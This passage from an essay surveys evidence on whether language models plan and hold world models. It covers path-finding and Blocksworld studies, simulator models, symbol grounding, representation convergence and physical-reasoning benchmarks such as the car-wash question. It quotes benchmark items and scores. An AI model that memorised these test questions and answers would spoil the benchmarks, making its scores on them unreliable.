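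The networks learned the task after small changes to the training. They succeeded when they had to write the path backwards and, on some of the easier graphs, when the researchers hid the earlier part of the answer and had them predict the whole path at once. So the networks were capable of finding the path, but ordinary next-token training hadn't taught them to.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reproduced the failure and found that models trained to predict several tokens at once did better on this and other planning tasks. But ordinary training began to work when the researchers replaced the paths with a tree that forks at each point. In a tree, the previous step doesn't determine the next one, so training rewards looking ahead at every step. The failure therefore requires one difficult choice followed by steps that are easy to copy. Bachmann and Nagarajan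 suspect, but did not test, that stories have this pattern too, because an author must think of the backstory that will resolve a conflict before writing the conflict.

### In the reasoning trace

The path problem becomes easy if the model can write "90, 6, 31, 4" before it answers. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, but a reasoning trace can be as long as the problem requires.

In the file example, the model might write in its trace that renaming red to blue would destroy the blue file, and that using a temporary name avoids this. The trace would then contain two possible actions, a prediction for each, and a comparison. If the comparison determines which command the agent issues, the agent has planned. LeCun's claim that language-model agents cannot imagine the effects of actions may hold for a model that answers immediately, but it poorly describes one that writes out those effects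 first.

The model writes the trace by reacting to the text so far, one token at a time, but this doesn't rule out planning. A chess program also executes one instruction at a time, and it plans because of what those instructions do together.

A more serious concern is that the written reasoning might not determine the choice. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but it had actually combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. The model gave that explanation after it had answered, though, and a trace written before the answer can affect it. Arghal and colleagues' grid experiments suggest that a model settles on an action while it writes, but they don't show that the written comparison determines the action.

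Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, has long argued that language models can't plan on their own. His group's benchmark, PlanBench, includes Blocksworld problems, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of them in 2023. When the group replaced the names of the moves with unrelated words, it solved fewer than 5%. The puzzles were otherwise the same, so GPT-4 had probably been relying on familiar wording. In 2024, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the reworded ones, but only about 24% of a set of harder problems that needed 20 to 40 moves.

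A high score on Blocksworld doesn't prove that a model plans, because one can always solve the puzzle by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) avoids Blocksworld because simple rules of thumb can do well on it, and uses Bachmann and Nagarajan's graphs instead. It trains models only on the final answer, so that they cannot plan in writing.

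*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple, argued that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses once puzzles become complex enough. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A reply by Alex Lawsen objected that the longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi. The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of planning because a standard procedure solves it without search. The Apple researchers found that giving models this procedure barely helped, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the moves rather than choosing them.

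In the 2026 block-stacking study, a model still failed many of the harder problems. But I doubt recent agents could finish week-long software tasks without ever comparing courses of action. I think reasoning models probably plan in their traces, though inferring this from their success alone would repeat the mistake of treating competence as planning.

### With the model as a simulator

A separate program can also run the search. It prompts a language model to propose several actions and predict the result of each, then scores the predictions and continues from the most promising ones. Shibo Hao and colleagues did this in 2023 using LLaMA, an open model from Meta. The 33-billion-parameter version produced better Blocksworld plans with this search than GPT-4 did by reasoning step by step.

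Such a system clearly plans, although some of the credit belongs to the software around the model, which Chen and colleagues call its harness. The harness searches, and the model supplies the knowledge of what each action would do. LeCun's slide is about how to build an agentic system, so it's fair to count the harness as part of the system. A language-model agent of this kind belongs on his System 2 side.

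How well it plans depends on how well the model predicts. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes two language models, released in June 2026, that the Qwen team trained specifically to predict what a software environment would return, given the history so far and an agent's next action. If the agent taps "Buy Now" in a shopping app, for example, the models write the code for the checkout screen. They learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment: terminals, software projects, web search, external tools, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers.

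The team tested the predictions on 2,170 samples from real interactions. Another language model compared each prediction with what happened and rated it on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency with earlier events. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model's average rating was 58.7 out of 100, which is not the percentage of predictions that were correct. The model scored 68 on software projects but only 38 on web search, where a good prediction requires knowing what is on the web.

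GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 58.3. Specialised training improved Qwen's model by about four points, but its near tie with GPT-5.4 suggests that a language model can learn a lot about what commands do without being built as a simulator.

The scoring is also relevant to LeCun's objection that generative models must predict unpredictable details. Qwen-AgentWorld has to write a timestamp or a process number when a terminal would show one, but the judge accepts any plausible value for these, while requiring exact matches for things like the contents of a file. LeCun's design would avoid the work of generating unpredictable details, but having to generate them didn't prevent the language model from predicting the parts that mattered.

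The team then used the larger model to simulate 4,000 environments in which a smaller Qwen model practised everyday computer tasks, and tested the resulting agent on two benchmarks. For comparison, they repeated the training with Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, as the simulator.

| Agent | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| After practice simulated by Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.7 | 47.8 |
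| After practice simulated by Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The agent that practiced in the better simulator performed better. On web search, an agent that practiced in a simulation designed to expose its weaknesses scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for one that practiced with a live search engine. Training a model to predict environments before training it to act also improved its results on seven agent benchmarks.

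However, these gains came from practice, and an agent can practise in a simulator and still act by reflex afterwards. Bush and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning researchers also use the word "planning" for methods that use a model only during training, but LeCun doesn't use it that way. *Qwen-AgentWorld* shows that a language model can predict the consequences of actions well enough for another model to learn from them.

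Searching with those predictions is harder, because a search selects plans that look good, including those that look good by mistake. Suppose an agent considers 100 plans, of which only one would work. Its simulator predicts success for a working plan 95% of the time and for a failing plan 5% of the time. On average, it will predict success for about six plans, at most one of which will work. Choosing among those six is far better than choosing at random from all 100, but still too unreliable for deleting files or spending money. The simulator's accuracy matters much less when the agent can test the selected plans by running their commands in a sandbox and undoing them.

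### What a competent policy leaves open

The competence theorem shows that a sufficiently competent agent has a world model, but not that it plans with that model. Richens and colleagues accept that deliberate planning isn't always necessary, since people often handle new tasks with quick rules of thumb.

Suppose an agent could reliably achieve any goal involving the red and blue files. Its policy would have to encode that renaming red to blue destroys the original blue file. But when someone asked it to swap the names, it might still choose a temporary name out of habit, without using that fact to predict anything.

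Someone could still recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, as in the proof, and give them to an ordinary planning program. That program could pursue goals the theorem doesn't cover, such as getting the robot through the sticky door before a deadline. If a highly competent language-model agent turned out not to plan, it would lack a search procedure rather than knowledge of how its environment works. A programmer could supply the search procedure if the environment were small enough to search.

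## Can a system trained mostly on text know the world the text describes?

Searching over the consequences of actions helps only if a system predicts those consequences correctly. LeCun doubts that a network can learn to do this from text, because text leaves out too much (the information claim). Nobody writes down exactly how a wet glass slips from a hand, so on his view a network that had read everything would still predict badly. Other critics argue that symbols learned only from other symbols stand for nothing (the reference claim). On this view, even a network whose sentences about glasses were always correct would not be talking about glasses. More or better data could answer the information claim, but correct predictions would not refute the reference claim.

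### Has a four-year-old seen more data than a language model?

In his Brown slides, LeCun supports the information claim with a calculation. A language model is typically trained on 3 × 10^13 tokens. At 3 bytes each, that is 0.9 × 10^14 bytes, which a person reading nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves have about two million fibres, and LeCun assumes that each carries one byte a second, so the child has received about 1.1 × 10^14 bytes of visual data. He concludes that the child has taken in more data than the language model was trained on.

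The two totals are close, but the child's depends heavily on the assumed data rate of the optic nerve. The Decoder's report on LeCun's debate with Brown gives that rate as 20 megabytes a second, which would make the child's total ten times larger. However, the article's own total of about 10^14 bytes fits only the slower rate.

A bigger problem is that bytes are a poor measure of what someone can learn. By LeCun's count, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes, the same number as in 1.6 billion words. Ordinary vision is also highly repetitive, because most of a room stays where it was a second ago. Text is less repetitive, and its writers have already drawn some of the conclusions a learner would otherwise have to draw from observation. For example, "Glass breaks when dropped on tile" summarizes many observations in 33 bytes.

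A child can learn that objects persist by looking again and finding them still there, but a second year of seeing the same furniture in the same place adds little to what the child learned in the first.

People blind from birth are a harder case for LeCun's inference. They receive no images through the optic nerve, yet they learn how objects fall, break and block one another, and they learn to navigate cities. Each auditory nerve has roughly 30,000 fibres, so by LeCun's method the ears deliver about 3% as much data as the eyes. If bytes determined how well a child understood the world, blind children would be far behind. But this doesn't show that text would be enough, because blind children also handle things and learn what their own actions do.

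Video models give another reason not to judge a system by the volume of its training data. V-JEPA 2, which is built on LeCun's architecture, trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. Yet robots still can't clear a dinner table, the task LeCun uses as an example.

The information claim is more convincing as a claim about coverage, because some knowledge, such as how firmly to grip a wet glass, may be hard to put into words. The strength of the claim then depends on which facts text omits and how many of them a network could infer from the rest.

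A system trained mostly on text can infer some facts about colour and space. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes experiments in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their RGB codes. GPT-3 then did well at supplying the codes for other colours. It also learned to use directions such as "left" and "east" in small grids made of text characters, even when the researchers rotated the grids. The rotated grids are the better evidence, because web pages list the codes of many named colours and GPT-3 may have been trained on them.

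### Do text and images lead to the same representations?

If text carries enough information about the visible world, a network trained on text might represent things much as a network trained on images does. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that both kinds of network are converging on one representation of reality as they improve. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

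The test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, then did the same for the captions with a language model. The score is the share of the ten pictures whose captions were also among the ten chosen captions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 13.5% for one pair of models, compared with about 1% by chance.

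When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, the score fell to 0.8%. It fell far less for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may just be another car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make, so their matches differ. When they counted the closest 1% of the collection instead of the closest ten pictures, the score was stable at every size. The models therefore agree about broad categories but not about finer similarities.

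Huh and colleagues also found that better language models matched vision models more closely. Koepke and colleagues extended the comparison to 55 language models. When they used tests of reasoning and knowledge to measure ability, they found that the trend levelled off among recent models.

These results weaken the case for convergence, but they don't establish the information claim. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, so a language model that reads it can't match the rest. Koepke and colleagues therefore tried longer descriptions. Agreement rose until the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model represent fine detail consistently but organise it differently. That difference wouldn't show that either kind lacks information, just as two collectors who know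 the same facts about a thousand photographs of cars might sort them differently, one by make and the other by camera angle.

High similarity scores can also overstate how much models have learned in common. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, reports follow-up work by Gröger and colleagues and suggests that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612 on a common measure of similarity). Untrained models can't share a picture of reality because they have learned nothing, so some of the similarity must come from their common design.

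Murphy and Brostow's (2026) experiment in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* is more persuasive because it intervenes on a model. For each word, they calculated the direction in a network's activations that most increases its tendency to output that word. They did this for Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, and for Qwen3-VL-2B, which also takes images. They then used 1,446 words to find the rotation that best aligned the two sets of directions, leaving out "dog" and "elephant". When they rotated Llama's direction from "dog" to "elephant" and added it to Qwen's activations for a photograph of a dog, Qwen reported an elephant.

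Qwen had been trained on images paired with text, which might explain the match, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with 19 image classifiers trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories without any text. After fitting a rotation on fewer than 600 category names, they could use a language model's directions to steer the classifiers towards categories left out of the fitting. The result concerns categories that people chose, not fine detail, so it is compatible with what Koepke and colleagues found. It is still good evidence that text carries much of the broad structure of the visible world.

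### The dictionary and the octopus

None of this would persuade someone who makes the reference claim, because two networks can represent the same relation between "dog" and "elephant" without either word standing for an animal. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) uses "relational grounding" for the structure of relations among representations, and "referential grounding" for the connection between representations and things beyond the model.

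Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more characters, and the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that receives only symbols can connect each symbol only to other symbols.
2. Connections among symbols do not determine what any of them stands for.
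3. Therefore the symbols mean nothing except to the people who interpret them.

A map illustrates the second premise. Suppose a network has learned the distances between all the world's cities. A mirror-image map has the same distances, so the distances alone don't determine which way is east. Further facts would rule out the mirror image, but Coelho Mollo and Millière note that philosophers have long thought that structural matches are too easy to find to establish reference.

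Harnad was criticizing programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought neural networks could be part of the solution. In his proposal, a network learns to pick out horses from the sensory patterns they produce, and "horse" becomes the name of that category. A learner who also had "stripes" could then acquire "zebra" from a description. Language models are neural networks, but those trained only on text have no sensory patterns to learn from.

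Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and starts answering them. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. The octopus sees only the form of the messages, and they argue that this relation can't be learned from form alone. They expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult.

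That prediction, which depends on the information claim, has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. Two castaways' messages also contain far less information about the world than a library does. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling, the castaways may never notice that the octopus has replaced their friend, but its messages still seem to have no meaning of their own. This version isolates the reference claim but removes the testable prediction.

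### How a vector could refer to something

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can escape the problem. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world:

- *Information.* The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long causal chain.
- *Selection.* Evolution, learning or training gave the state the function of carrying that information.

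Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire, because nothing gave it the function of indicating fire. Some neurons in the visual cortex represent edges, because evolution selected them for detecting edges. This history of selection also explains how a representation can be wrong. A neuron whose function is to detect edges misrepresents the scene if it fires when no edge is there.

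Language models meet the information condition through the people who wrote their training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still refer to it because they learned about it from others, in a chain that leads back to the material. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as another link in such a chain. If they are right, Harnad's two premises could be true and his conclusion still false, because a symbol's history could make it refer to something even if the system couldn't discover the referent by examining its symbols.

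The selection condition is harder to meet, because training a model to predict the next token rewards it for matching text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training, in which people rate answers for qualities that include accuracy. If this training preserves an internal state because that state helps the model answer questions about uranium correctly, the state has acquired the function of tracking facts about uranium. They argue more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in closed domains such as board games, where tracking the position helps a model predict legal moves.

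Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a model trained on human ratings gets its connection to the world from the raters. Theories that tie reference to selection became credible by explaining animals, which evolved to feed and flee, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language. The objection is serious where raters can't check the facts, because a rater who believes a falsehood will reward the model for repeating it. It is weaker when the reward depends on an outcome, as when a model learns programming from tests that run its code.

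Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model with referring states understands language or has a mind. Cojocariu holds that grounding also requires an organism's experience of a world that matters to it, and concludes that no test in language could distinguish this experience from sufficiently powerful mastery of language. On that view, better answers from a language model could never be evidence of grounding.

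### Models that also see, hear and act

Leading models now train on images as well as text, many also on audio or video, and they act through tools. The byte comparison and the octopus therefore both describe a kind of system that developers have largely moved beyond.

The change mainly helps with the information claim, since pictures and recordings show things that writers leave out. A modest number of links between words and images may also help a great deal. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) observes that a dictionary stops being circular once a reader knows enough of its words from some other source. Something similar seems to be true of networks. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers connected a vision network to a language model with a single linear projection, without changing either network. The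 combined system could caption images.

Images are a weaker answer to the claim about reference, because a network receives pixels as numbers, just as it does tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and does from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings. The network would link its representation of "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick, but it would still have learned only from recordings of people's contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

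In a later post about the paper on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects perception and action with success. Such training can preserve an internal state because it helps the robot bring about a result in the world, and this is much closer to the animal case. Agents that use tools also raise the question of whether the network refers or the whole system does, including its memory and tools.

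LeCun doubts that adding images to a token predictor can work. His slides state that token-based generative models "simply do not work" with high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data. Part of the difficulty is that predicted images can blur. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a network that minimises its average error in each pixel will predict a faint ball in both places. A token-based model instead sorts image patches into a finite set of codes and gives each code a probability. It can then give left and right equal probability and sample one, which avoids the blur but doesn't resolve LeCun's objection about unpredictable details.

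VideoPoet, from Google, and Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, generate short video clips by predicting one visual token after another. LeCun's statement is therefore false if "work" means producing plausible images, but easier to defend if it means learning how objects behave, because a clip can look convincing and still get the physics wrong. In robotics, Google's RT-2 outputs motor commands as tokens, whereas π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, generates continuous movements by another method. That choice suggests that tokens have real drawbacks for fine control.

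Many models avoid the difficulty by taking in images without generating any. Qwen3-VL, for example, encodes image patches as continuous vectors and outputs text. LeCun's objection to generation doesn't apply to such a model, but a version of the information claim still does. If a network is trained only to predict words, its training does little to make it learn visual details that nobody mentions.

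### What success at real tasks would show

The competence theorem can help to test the information claim, because Richens and colleagues define success by what happens in the environment. Suppose a robot controlled by a language model has read the tenants' messages about the sticky kitchen door but has never pushed it. If the robot bets well enough on how often the door will open, its policy contains that probability to within the bound, and the text must have carried enough information to supply it, however many bytes the text contained. The test works only if the robot doesn't practise on the door first, because practice could also supply the information.

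The goals must also be about the door itself because, as Cifuentes notes, the guarantee doesn't cover goals about observations alone. An agent could write an answer that the tenant believes but that is wrong about the door.

The theorem can't settle the reference claim. Suppose a programmer builds a simulated flat whose door opens exactly as often as a real flat's door. An agent trained in the simulation and an agent trained in the real flat could have identical policies, in which case an observer would extract the same probabilities from both. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, whether those probabilities are about a door or a piece of software depends on each agent's history, which the extraction procedure doesn't use.

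## What do failures on simple physical and spatial tasks show?

People can check whether a language model's answers about physical things are right, whatever its words refer to. Critics have often posed questions that a child could answer and predicted that a system trained on text never would. Several of these predictions have failed, but some of the questions have proved surprisingly hard for models.

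### Questions that models were supposed to fail

LeCun's best-known prediction, made on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, was that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He thought this was so obvious that no text explained it. GPT-4, released 14 months later, easily answered questions of this kind. A network can probably work out the unwritten rule from what people write about cups on trays and luggage on trains.

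In March 2023 LeCun posed a puzzle about seven gears arranged in a circle, each meshed with both its neighbours. If someone turns gear 3 clockwise, which way does gear 7 turn? Meshed gears must turn in opposite directions, which is impossible in a loop with an odd number of gears, so none of them can move. GPT-4 at first named a direction. It got the answer right when a user told it to think step by step and added that the puzzle came from LeCun, who doubted its abilities. Reasoning models now write out such steps without being told to, and the argument is much simpler than the mathematics they can do.

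According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, GPT-3 avoided many of the mistakes Gary Marcus had found in GPT-2, and GPT-4 correctly answered a set of questions he had used to criticize GPT-3.

A harder question for models, which spread in February 2026, asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They have to drive, because the car must be there. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 42 of the 53 recommended walking. When each model answered ten times, five were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 were never right. The reason given in most wrong answers was that walking such a short distance saves time and fuel.

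Many people also got the question wrong. Of 10,000 people who had to choose between the two options, 71.5% chose to drive, about the same rate as GPT-5. In Opper's later poll of 35 models, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 still answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive".

Sceptics took the failures as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent after all, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*. LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that language models are "just never going to get there" on everyday matters that need a little common sense. The five models that always chose to drive count against that "never", but the other 48 failed at least some of the time.

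### What broader tests find

A critic can search through hundreds of questions for one that models get wrong, so larger tests are better evidence. *ViSRA* (2026) describes VSI-Bench, which has more than 5,000 questions about videos filmed on walks through indoor spaces. A typical question is whether the sofa would be to your left, to your right or behind you if you stood by the stove facing the television.

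GPT-4o scored 34% on VSI-Bench. The newest results, from *Space-X* (November 2026), are for Gemini-3.8-Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models. Space-X is an agent system that selects the relevant parts of the video for the model and keeps a record of objects and events across frames. The table compares its scores with those of people, whom the benchmark's creators tested on a small subset of the questions in 2024. On measurement questions, close answers earn partial credit.

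| Question type | People | Gemini-3.8-Flash | Gemini-3.8-Flash with Space-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of an object | 60 | 73 | 73 |
| Size of the room | 46 | 51 | 55 |
| Distance in metres | 47 | 30 | 40 |
| Which object is closer | 95 | 60 | 71 |
| Direction from another viewpoint | 96 | 53 | 67 |
| Order in which objects appear | 100 | 59 | 87 |
| Average of all eight types | 79 | 53 | 66 |

The average scores combine very different results for different kinds of task. The model estimates the sizes of objects better than people do, perhaps because its training text includes typical measurements for things like sofas. It does far worse than people on tasks that require imagining standing somewhere else in the room, and these tasks are closer to what critics mean by a grasp of space.

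Models also do badly when they have to say how to handle an object in a picture. Sattigeri (2026), in *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*, cites an earlier benchmark on which 33 models averaged 40% on objects with moving parts, while people scored about 99%. Sattigeri then showed eight models pictures of 19 such objects, including cameras, refrigerators and a toilet, and asked which of five motions, such as push or pull, a robot should apply. All eight, including GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, scored below the 53% they would have got by always answering "pull".

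Some test questions include irrelevant numbers that make a physical problem look like arithmetic. One question in SimpleBench describes someone adding ice cubes to a frying pan at various times while an egg fries, and asks how many whole cubes are in the pan after three minutes. The answer is zero because the ice has melted. Nine people averaged 84% on the benchmark. The best model scored 42% in late 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 76% a year later.

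*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a harsher test of this kind, with 1,145 requests for help with something impossible, such as filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem and declined to go along with it 55% of the time, the best result of 12 models. GPT-5.5 did so 46% of the time, and eight models less than 30% of the time. The researchers rewrote the questions until a strong model failed them, so these figures do not estimate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. The paper also reports no score for people.

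### The missing robot and the missing car

LeCun's favourite examples of physical failure involve cars and robots rather than chatbots. "Where are my Level-5 self-driving car and my domestic robot?" he asks in his Brown slides. A Level-5 car could drive itself anywhere a person could drive. According to IT之家, he concluded in Seoul in October that language is easy for machines and the real world is hard, because teenagers learn to drive in a few hours of practice while no robot can do a task without training.

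Driverless taxis are already an ordinary service in some places. In early 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week across six American metropolitan areas. Its cars are Level 4, meaning they drive themselves only in areas and conditions the company has approved. Household robots are much less capable. 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 humanoid robot, NEO, in October 2025, and planned to have human operators remotely guide it through chores it hadn't learned.

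None of this is obviously about language models. LeCun was already comparing teenagers with self-driving cars in 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, but he was then criticizing reinforcement learning and training on labelled examples. He proposed having machines fill in missing parts of their data instead. He said this had been "unbelievably successful" for language, but nobody had made it work for video. The example shows that all current machines are slow to learn to drive, but not that predicting tokens makes them slow.

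The comparison also leaves out most of the teenager's training. LeCun agreed with Fridman that people learn to drive quickly because of what they already know. A new driver doesn't have to go over a cliff to learn not to steer towards it. The 20 hours come after 17 years of watching and handling things, so a fairer comparison would be with a system that had spent years learning about the world before its first lesson.

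In *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, an interview from his time at Meta, LeCun conceded that fully self-driving (Level-5) cars without common sense are "entirely possible", provided that people "engineer the hell out of it". If he is right, the absence of such cars may show only that the engineering is unfinished.

A shortage of data is a plausible explanation for the failures of household robots. Dubois estimates that there are a billion recorded robot actions, compared with ten trillion tokens of text, and having so little data would handicap any design that learns from examples. The robot's body could also be at fault, and a simple test is to have a person control it remotely. If the person can clear a table this way, the robot's hands and cameras are good enough for the job, and the fault is in the software that normally controls it.

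Researchers can also test a language model in a body so simple that hardware hardly matters. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 as the driver of a small robot. When the robot moved forward and an object left the camera's view as a result, the model correctly inferred where the object should now be. Told to knock down a toy penguin, it hit the penguin, backed up to see whether it had fallen, and hit it again if it hadn't. The study was short and tested only one model on a few tasks. Still, inferring where an unseen object is after a movement means predicting the effect of an action, and LeCun says in his slides that language-model agents have no way to do this.

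### Why failing doesn't show that a model is missing

A system can give a wrong answer about the physical world for at least four reasons:

- *Missing model.* Nothing in the system predicts what the action would do.
- *Wrong model.* The system predicts the outcome, but incorrectly.
- *Unused model.* The system could predict the outcome correctly but answers without doing so.
- *Poor perception.* The system misreads the scene, and its prediction would be right for the scene it thinks it sees.

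Critics usually assume the first. To check, researchers can remove one of the other causes and see whether the failure goes away.

*Thinking with Spatial Code for Physical-World Video Reasoning* (2026) does this for perception. The researchers converted VSI-Bench videos into explicit 3D descriptions of the scene and gave these to a language model. It scored 60% when their vision system produced the descriptions and 73% when the descriptions were accurate, so at least 13 points of the shortfall came from errors in perception. But the descriptions also do some of the spatial work for the language model. Someone who has the coordinates of the stove, the television and the sofa can answer a question about direction using geometry, without having to build up a picture of the room from a moving camera. The experiment doesn't show that the model could do that part itself.

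In Sattigeri's follow-up, "push" was the right answer for eight of the 19 objects, yet the eight models gave it once in 64 attempts. They had answered a different question, so the result doesn't show that they lacked the knowledge that buttons need pushing. Shown a camera, they explained how to pick it up, while the expected answer was to press its button. When Sattigeri named the part, every model improved, with Claude Fable 5 rising from 37% to 89% and GPT-5 from 47% to 95%.

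Part of the original failure therefore came from the test, since picking up a camera is a sensible thing for a robot to do. But the models were weak at finding where a robot should touch the objects. On average, none of them pointed closer to the right spot than a program that always pointed to the centre of the picture. The improved scores also don't prove that the models understand mechanics, as Sattigeri acknowledges. Someone who had never seen a button could learn from text that the word goes with "push".

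The car-wash question involves no images, so poor image recognition can't explain the failures. The evidence suggests that models often have the relevant knowledge but don't use it. In one of Wunderlich's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway", and then chose to walk. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked the same model the question 20 times without further instructions, and it was wrong every time. It was right 85% of the time when the prompt made it set out the situation and the task before recommending an action. Adding facts about the user's car and where it was parked helped much less, raising the score to 30%. The instructions that worked best contained no information about cars, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed.

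That remedy can fail inside a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tried the same instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 trials. When the instructions were part of a long prompt of the kind companies use in their products, the model was right between 0% and 30% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that models suppress what they know. They took models that had gone along with an impossible request and asked about the same facts without the misleading task, and the models could often supply them. But they tested only cases where the model had noticed the problem in its original answer and helped anyway, so it had already shown that it knew the facts. The result is weaker evidence about the larger group of failures, in which the model never mentioned the problem. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, failed this way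 on 31% of the questions.

The distinction between "used" and "unused" may be too simple. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly seven open models, answering without a reasoning trace, preferred walking as the distance to the car wash rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference faded with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, whereas distance would make no difference to a model that treated the presence of the car as a requirement. The need to bring the car shifted every answer towards driving by a roughly constant amount, but the shift was too small to change the recommendation of six of the seven models at short range. Those six began to recommend driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car did affect their answers, but as one factor among others.

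If a language model has a wrong world model, its mistakes fit together. Researchers can check for this by asking many connected questions and reconstructing the world that the answers imply, as one study did with a network trained on New York taxi routes. Scattered errors would suggest that the language model has no stable world model.

To show that a system lacks a world model, a critic has to rule out other explanations for its failure. The test should describe the scene accurately, name the part that matters and require the system to predict the outcome before it chooses. If the system still does no better than guessing across many versions of the question, a missing world model is the best explanation. The car-wash question on its own falls far short of this standard.

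### Why a right answer can mislead too

Defenders of language models make the opposite mistake when they treat each solved puzzle as proof of understanding. In another poll by Opper, the search-based model Sonar Pro correctly recommended taking the car, but it had read the solution: it supported its answer by citing descriptions of the "AI car wash test" and of how models fail it. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here’s Why*, goes further. He thinks any correct answer a model gives to a logic problem proves only that its training data contained plenty of similar reasoning.

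Toyama's view is too sweeping, because it would explain away any success, including proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before. It is still a fair warning about famous puzzles such as LeCun's gears and his pushed table. These have been online for years, so we learn little when a new model gets them right.

An answer can also be right by accident. Sonar, a smaller relative of Sonar Pro, passed Wunderlich's first test with the argument that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. Its answers in all ten later runs contained the same argument but recommended walking.

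Li and colleagues found a more systematic way for a model to be right for the wrong reason. A model that always prefers the cautious option will answer "drive" whether or not it accounts for where the car is. Asking whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card exposes this bias, since the car no longer needs to be there. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which changing a word or two removes the hidden requirement, and asked people and ten models to choose.

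| | Met the requirement when it applied | Acted as if it applied when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

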